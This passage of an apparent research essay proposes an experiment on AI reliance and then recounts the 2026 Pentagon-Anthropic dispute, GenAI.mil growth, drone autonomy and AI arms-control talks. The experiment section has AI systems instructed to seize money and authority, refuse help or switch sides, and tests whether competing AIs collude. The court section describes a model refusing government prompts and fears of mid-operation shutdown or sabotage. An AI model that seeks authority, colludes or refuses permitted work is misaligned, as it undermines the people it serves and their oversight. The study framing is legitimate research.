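| Another team | Two equally good systems, which compete for both teams' business |
| A fixed target score | The same two competing systems |

The AI systems would have instructions to collect as much money and authority as they could. Each could ask for a share of its team's winnings, or for the right to make certain decisions that the team could not overrule until the end of the session. It could also refuse to help, or offer to help the opposing team if there was one. In the fixed-price condition, the system would charge what competing systems had charged in a pilot study and could not ask for authority.

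These conditions allow each of the argument's claims to be tested separately. If rivalry between AI systems limits their leverage, competing systems should get less in total than the system that sells to only one team. If rivalry between factions increases reliance on AI, teams facing an opponent should delegate more than teams trying to reach a target. And if competition matters only because it makes AI cheaper, as in the contest model, two competing systems should lead to about as much delegation as one system at the same low price.

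In the last session, the researchers would switch off one team's AI without warning and later switch off both. They would measure a team's dependence by how much worse it did when only its own AI was off. They would also compare its unaided play with that of teams that had never had AI, to see whether its ability to play without AI had weakened. If both teams' skills had declined equally, each might still win half the time, so the researchers would also need to test every team against a standard opponent.

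The researchers could test the effect of speed by varying the time allowed for each move from several minutes to a few seconds and recording how often people overruled their AI. They could test the effect of fear by falsely telling some teams that their opponents relied heavily on AI, which would show whether the belief alone makes people delegate more. This adapts a method from *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), in which all the players were human but some were presented to their opponents as AI.

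Another version could let the competing AI systems message each other, to see whether they would agree to raise their demands. A separate version could use systems that serve their teams faithfully and ask for nothing. If teams delegated as much to these systems as to ones that make demands, the pressure to delegate would come from the contest between people rather than from the AI's behavior.

Such a study is feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions, researchers would need about 64 contests in each. The five main conditions would require roughly 1,150 people, about half as many as took part in the group bargaining experiment. However, six weeks is too short for a profession to lose its skills, and small cash prizes can't reproduce the fear of losing a war. The study also couldn't show whether deployed AI systems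 would seek authority without being told to, because the researchers would choose the systems' goals.

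## Deployed AI: the Pentagon's change of suppliers and contests with AI on both sides

In 2026 the US military replaced its main AI supplier during a war, after the supplier refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model. Because this was not an experiment, nobody can say what the Pentagon would have done under other conditions, but the stakes were real and officials could hand real authority to AI.

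### Four contracts and one supplier

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic worked with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, and Claude became the first leading AI model on highly restricted classified networks, as Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that by February 2026 the agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

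In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceXAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He presumably meant classified work, since staff could already use Google's Gemini for unclassified tasks. The four contracts therefore made changing suppliers look easier than it was.

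The four contracts together were worth at most $800 million, about 0.05 percent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027. As in the contest model, spending is a poor measure of reliance on AI.

### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even to carry out offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger before, and while they were in force it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

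The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform meant to give the Pentagon's whole workforce access to AI. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans but gave up most of the others. Amodei argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life.

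In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one too.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and military contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the two threats were contradictory, since they treated the company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

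Anthropic refused. On February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reports.

### How much leverage Anthropic had

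A supplier's leverage depends partly on how long its customer would need to replace it. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On September 10 Michael said that the move was about 90 percent complete and that work on Maven, Palantir's military data platform, had switched months earlier. The Pentagon therefore needed more than six months to replace one supplier with others that had held contracts since 2025. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude in March, commanders would have had no ready replacement in the middle of a campaign.

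Anthropic did not use this advantage. Amodei offered to keep Claude available for as long as the military needed it and to help with the move to another supplier. The company also could not plausibly threaten to help the other side, because it had already cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a decision Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic gave up both threats a kingmaker can make, withholding help and joining the other side, and kept only an ordinary supplier's right to turn down a contract.

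Competition clearly weakened Anthropic's position, as the bargaining models predict, because OpenAI was ready to replace it the same day. But the Pentagon could also punish a seller for refusing, which buyers in those models can't do. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), while its contract was worth at most $200 million. Even if no other company had made a comparable model, Hegseth could have tried to use the Defense Production Act to keep Claude and remove the limits. Competition and coercion both weakened Anthropic's position, so we can't tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

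The other suppliers may not have been full substitutes at first. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In August the government was still discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. Michael says that soldiers using Maven came to much prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found SpaceXAI's Grok far faster than either. However, he led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations and would be unlikely to say that the military had lost a better product.

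The Pentagon may also have ended up with one of the limits it had rejected. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hurriedly added the surveillance limits that Anthropic had wanted after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure from inside and outside the company. If employees at every AI company object to the same use, the Pentagon can replace any one supplier and still meet the same objection from the next, even if the companies have not agreed to act together. Competing firms influence governments in a similar way when they all dislike the same policy. In this case, the pressure came from employees and critics, not from the AI systems.

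Accounts differed on whether the move was complete by October. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). Sankar was in a position to know, because Palantir had built Claude into Maven, but he was also vouching for a product his company sells.

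### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the designations while the lawsuit proceeded, as The Volokh Conspiracy reports in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the other designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's main argument had been that Anthropic could sabotage Claude after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

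A month later the appeals court upheld the first designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model might shut down without warning and make a military operation fail.

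Seventeen former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, urged the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. According to Vincent, they argue that no other court can revisit the ruling, so it will determine how the Pentagon may treat every defense contractor. If they are right, a supplier that asks for limits will risk much more than one contract, and it will have less leverage even if it has few competitors.

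Katsas's concern applies to AI models as well as to the companies that make them. Even if a company promises not to withdraw its product, as Anthropic did, its model may still refuse tasks it was trained to avoid. Lin's order describes a minor case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Having several suppliers protects an army against such refusals only if their models refuse different things.

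### Counting GenAI.mil's users

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, GenAI.mil was growing quickly. Officials have given several figures for its use.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January or December 2025 | 80,000 | People using generative AI |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" |
| August 31, 2026 | 1.7 million | Users |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have used it |
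| September 22, 2026 | About 500,000 | People using it almost every day |
| Reported September 24, 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

Sources differ on when the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users. Constantin (2026) gives that figure for the launch of GenAI.mil in December 2025, in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. But Michael's deputy, James Mazol, connected it with the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier, as Harper reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). At that time, staff used models that the Air Force's research laboratory and other military offices had built. By Mazol's account, the growth took about 20 months and began with those earlier tools.

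The later figures don't fit together either. If 1.5 million people had used the platform every day in June, Mazol should have found far more than half a million near-daily users in September. The June figure probably included people who used it only occasionally. Graham reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) that more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week, which is impossible if only 1.7 million had ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating an old number. The Pentagon had already given the figure of 1.7 million on August 31, the day it added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, and many people may have joined in the next three weeks.

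In early 2025, 80,000 people used any generative AI, and in September 2026 half a million used it almost every day. This cautious comparison shows a sixfold increase, while the largest figure implies a 25-fold increase. Regular use may have grown more than sixfold, because some of the original 80,000 probably used AI only occasionally.

Competition between suppliers on the platform can't explain most of this growth. GenAI.mil offered only Gemini until August 31, and by then it already had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Claude's main role had been on classified networks, while GenAI.mil handles unclassified work. Anthropic therefore lost its leverage in one part of the Pentagon while the number of users grew mostly in another. This is compatible with the contest model, where use depends on how cheap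 AI is and not on how many companies sell it, but it doesn't support the idea that the change of suppliers caused the growth.

Rivalry between countries is a more likely cause, judging by what officials say. The White House's AI Action Plan says the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively for the United States to remain the world's leading military power. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". In the contest model, a faction that gives up AI alone does lose badly, but that is no argument against both factions slowing down together.

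The Pentagon might have adopted AI just as quickly without a rival, since private companies use it for the same kinds of paperwork. Pressure from superiors also contributed to adoption. On the day of the launch, a message with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on employees' screens. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. A count of users therefore doesn't show how many people rely on AI and how many are just following orders.

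### Authority, fallback and the platform's limits

A clerk who uses ChatGPT to draft a job description gives it some work but very little authority. Most of the military's work is unclassified, and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The staff who did this work without AI in 2025 can presumably still do it. The published figures don't show whether an office could meet its deadlines if GenAI.mil went down for a month, but the Pentagon could find out by switching it off in a few offices.

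Some users complain that the platform can't do enough. One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home, even as the Pentagon was removing it from its networks, and could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect other software or give the AI access to an email inbox. This is hard to reconcile with another official's claim, made earlier in the year, that staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents. Perhaps some offices have more access than others, or "agent" can mean something quite simple.

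Stanley told an audience in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", because neither the Pentagon nor industry has enough computing capacity to run it all. He wants staff to use smaller models when they are good enough. A shortage of computing power would slow the growth of reliance on AI, much as steeply rising costs do in the contest model.

Classified networks matter more, because commanders use them for operations. Mazol says the Pentagon will extend leading AI models to its secret and top-secret networks. Michael wants several models there because the best one changes every month or even every week. Using several is sensible protection against a weak or difficult supplier, but it also removes a reason for caution. When everything depended on one company, a commander could worry about losing AI and keep other ways of working in reserve. With three companies ready to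 replace one another, those reserves look like a waste of money. The Pentagon has clearly reduced its dependence on each company, but nobody has measured whether its dependence on AI in general has grown as a result.

### Drones in Ukraine

The Pentagon's dispute involved one faction and several suppliers, but in the war between Russia and Ukraine, two factions use AI against each other. Both armies jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. One solution is software that recognizes the target and completes the attack if the drone loses its signal. Each army's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to leave the last moments of an attack to AI. But this rivalry has not forced them to rely on AI, because they also use drones that trail a long fiber-optic cable, which keeps a human pilot in control to the end.

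In February 2026, four years into the full-scale war, Amodei described the weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous, unlike weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. People still did an important part of the work, and they could do more if necessary by flying drones by hand, but more of those drones would fail under heavy jamming. An army's fallback to human control can weaken because the enemy has improved, even if its own people have kept all their skills.

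The war may also affect countries outside it. Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, because they show which weapons work and help those weapons spread. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge, and they think an arms race is already visible. They also expect some armies at war to deploy AI before it is safe if making it safe would slow them down, although armies have their own reasons to want weapons that behave predictably.

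Drone use can spread through human skill without AI, as it has so far among Mexican cartels. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by the cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared.

### Attack and defense in cyberspace

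Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations. Amodei says that the company also shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to misuse Claude. The attackers could act without Anthropic's consent as long as the company had not yet blocked their access.

In the bargaining models, a seller decides who gets its help. But a company that can't reliably keep one side out can't promise the other side exclusive use or charge for it. Stolen or disguised access also lets a faction use AI without giving its maker anything in return. The company's leverage falls while the number of factions using AI rises, even if it is the only supplier.

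In these cases both sides used AI or tried to, but the cases don't show that either side started because the other had. Spies would want help breaking into networks even if no defender used AI, and software companies would want help finding their own mistakes even if no attacker did. Stronger evidence of a race would be organizations that bought AI defenses soon after an AI-assisted attack, or attackers who changed their methods after meeting such defenses, as they do in Bono's model. Security staff can still investigate break-ins and repair software without AI, but it is less certain that they could keep up if attackers used AI to attempt many more break-ins.

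### Public comments and court filings

Public consultations show how volume can push people out of a task. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation. Broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old college student submitted millions in favor. Schneier and Sanders's essay *Is AI Good for Democracy?* uses this episode to show that the race began with software much simpler than today's AI. By one 2025 estimate, people were already using AI to help write a fifth of the submissions to another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

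Agencies are turning to AI to sort and answer the comments they receive, and congressional staff use it for letters from constituents. In this contest, one side's use of AI clearly encourages the other's. An official who can read 200 comments a day would need 25,000 working days, or about 100 years, to read five million. The official can read as well as before, but can no longer read every comment without software. To go back to working without it, an agency would have to reduce the number of comments, for example by checking that each comes from a real person.

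The order of events was different in Brazil. Courts there began using AI to sort cases and then faced a growing number of cases filed with AI help. The courts had not adopted AI in response to those filings, and people had a reason to use it whatever the courts did, because it made preparing a case cheaper. The extra cases now make it harder for the courts to stop using AI, although judges could presumably still sort cases themselves if they had fewer of them or more staff.

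A greater volume of comments can sometimes help. Schneier and Sanders point out that agencies find it easy to dismiss general comments and pay more attention to specific ones. Most people don't have time to study a proposed rule and explain how it would affect them, but AI makes this easy. Companies could always pay lawyers to write detailed comments, so citizens who can now write them with AI are at less of a disadvantage. Giving both factions equally good AI likewise helps the weaker one in the contest model when the two are unequal.

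That gain depends on someone taking the comments seriously. Schneier and Sanders warn that constituents lose if officials use AI to dismiss their views with automatic replies. A citizen's AI and an agency's AI could then exchange ever more detailed letters that no person reads.

### Who profits from these races

Schneier and Sanders argue that a handful of large American companies profit whichever side leads. The Pentagon's change of suppliers fits this argument if the companies are treated as a group. Anthropic lost business while OpenAI and SpaceXAI gained it, and the military kept buying AI. The companies did not need to coordinate to benefit from the Pentagon's wish to stay ahead of its rivals.

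But a company can have large sales and small rents. Where customers can switch freely, the models predict high sales at prices close to cost. Schneier and Sanders write of trillions of dollars from chips, data centers and advanced AI models. Much of this money pays for equipment, so the total doesn't show how much AI developers keep. In high-speed trading, the exchanges earned most from services that no competitor could supply. By the same reasoning, the AI company to watch is the one whose customers can't leave, even if another has higher sales.

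Schneier and Sanders recommend antitrust enforcement, protections for human rights and public alternatives to corporate AI. More competition and publicly funded models would probably reduce what companies can charge. In the contest model, however, cheaper AI leads rival factions to use more of it and makes it harder for any one of them to give it up alone. Policies that limit the power of AI companies could therefore increase dependence on AI, unless governments also protect people's ability to work without it.

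### Attempts at mutual limits

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should always keep AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

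Bessent's description overlaps with one of the limits that Anthropic refused to give up in February. The American government can consistently reject such a limit from a supplier and still seek it from China, because Anthropic's contract restricted only the American military, while an agreement with China would restrict both countries' militaries. However, the 17 former officials say the Pentagon has not reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with an American commitment to keep military AI within international law.

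International rules for autonomous weapons are developing slowly. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start work on them. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. By comparison, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users less than nine months after its launch.

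A promise of human control would be hard to check, for much the same reason Scharre thinks it would be hard to check limits on the number of AI systems. An inspector might confirm that an officer approves every attack, but not that the officer has time to think about it. Such a promise also wouldn't limit how much armies depend on AI. If AI finds a target, ranks it above others and recommends a weapon, and an officer then has 30 seconds to approve the attack or reject it, the army has kept a person in the decision. But it might have no targets to choose from without AI.

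Armies could hold regular exercises without AI to preserve their ability to fight without it. They could do this without a treaty or even a rival's cooperation. An army that can manage for a week without AI is harder for an enemy to disable with a cyberattack and harder for a supplier to pressure. The exercises would take time and money, but neither army would have to give up AI in a war.
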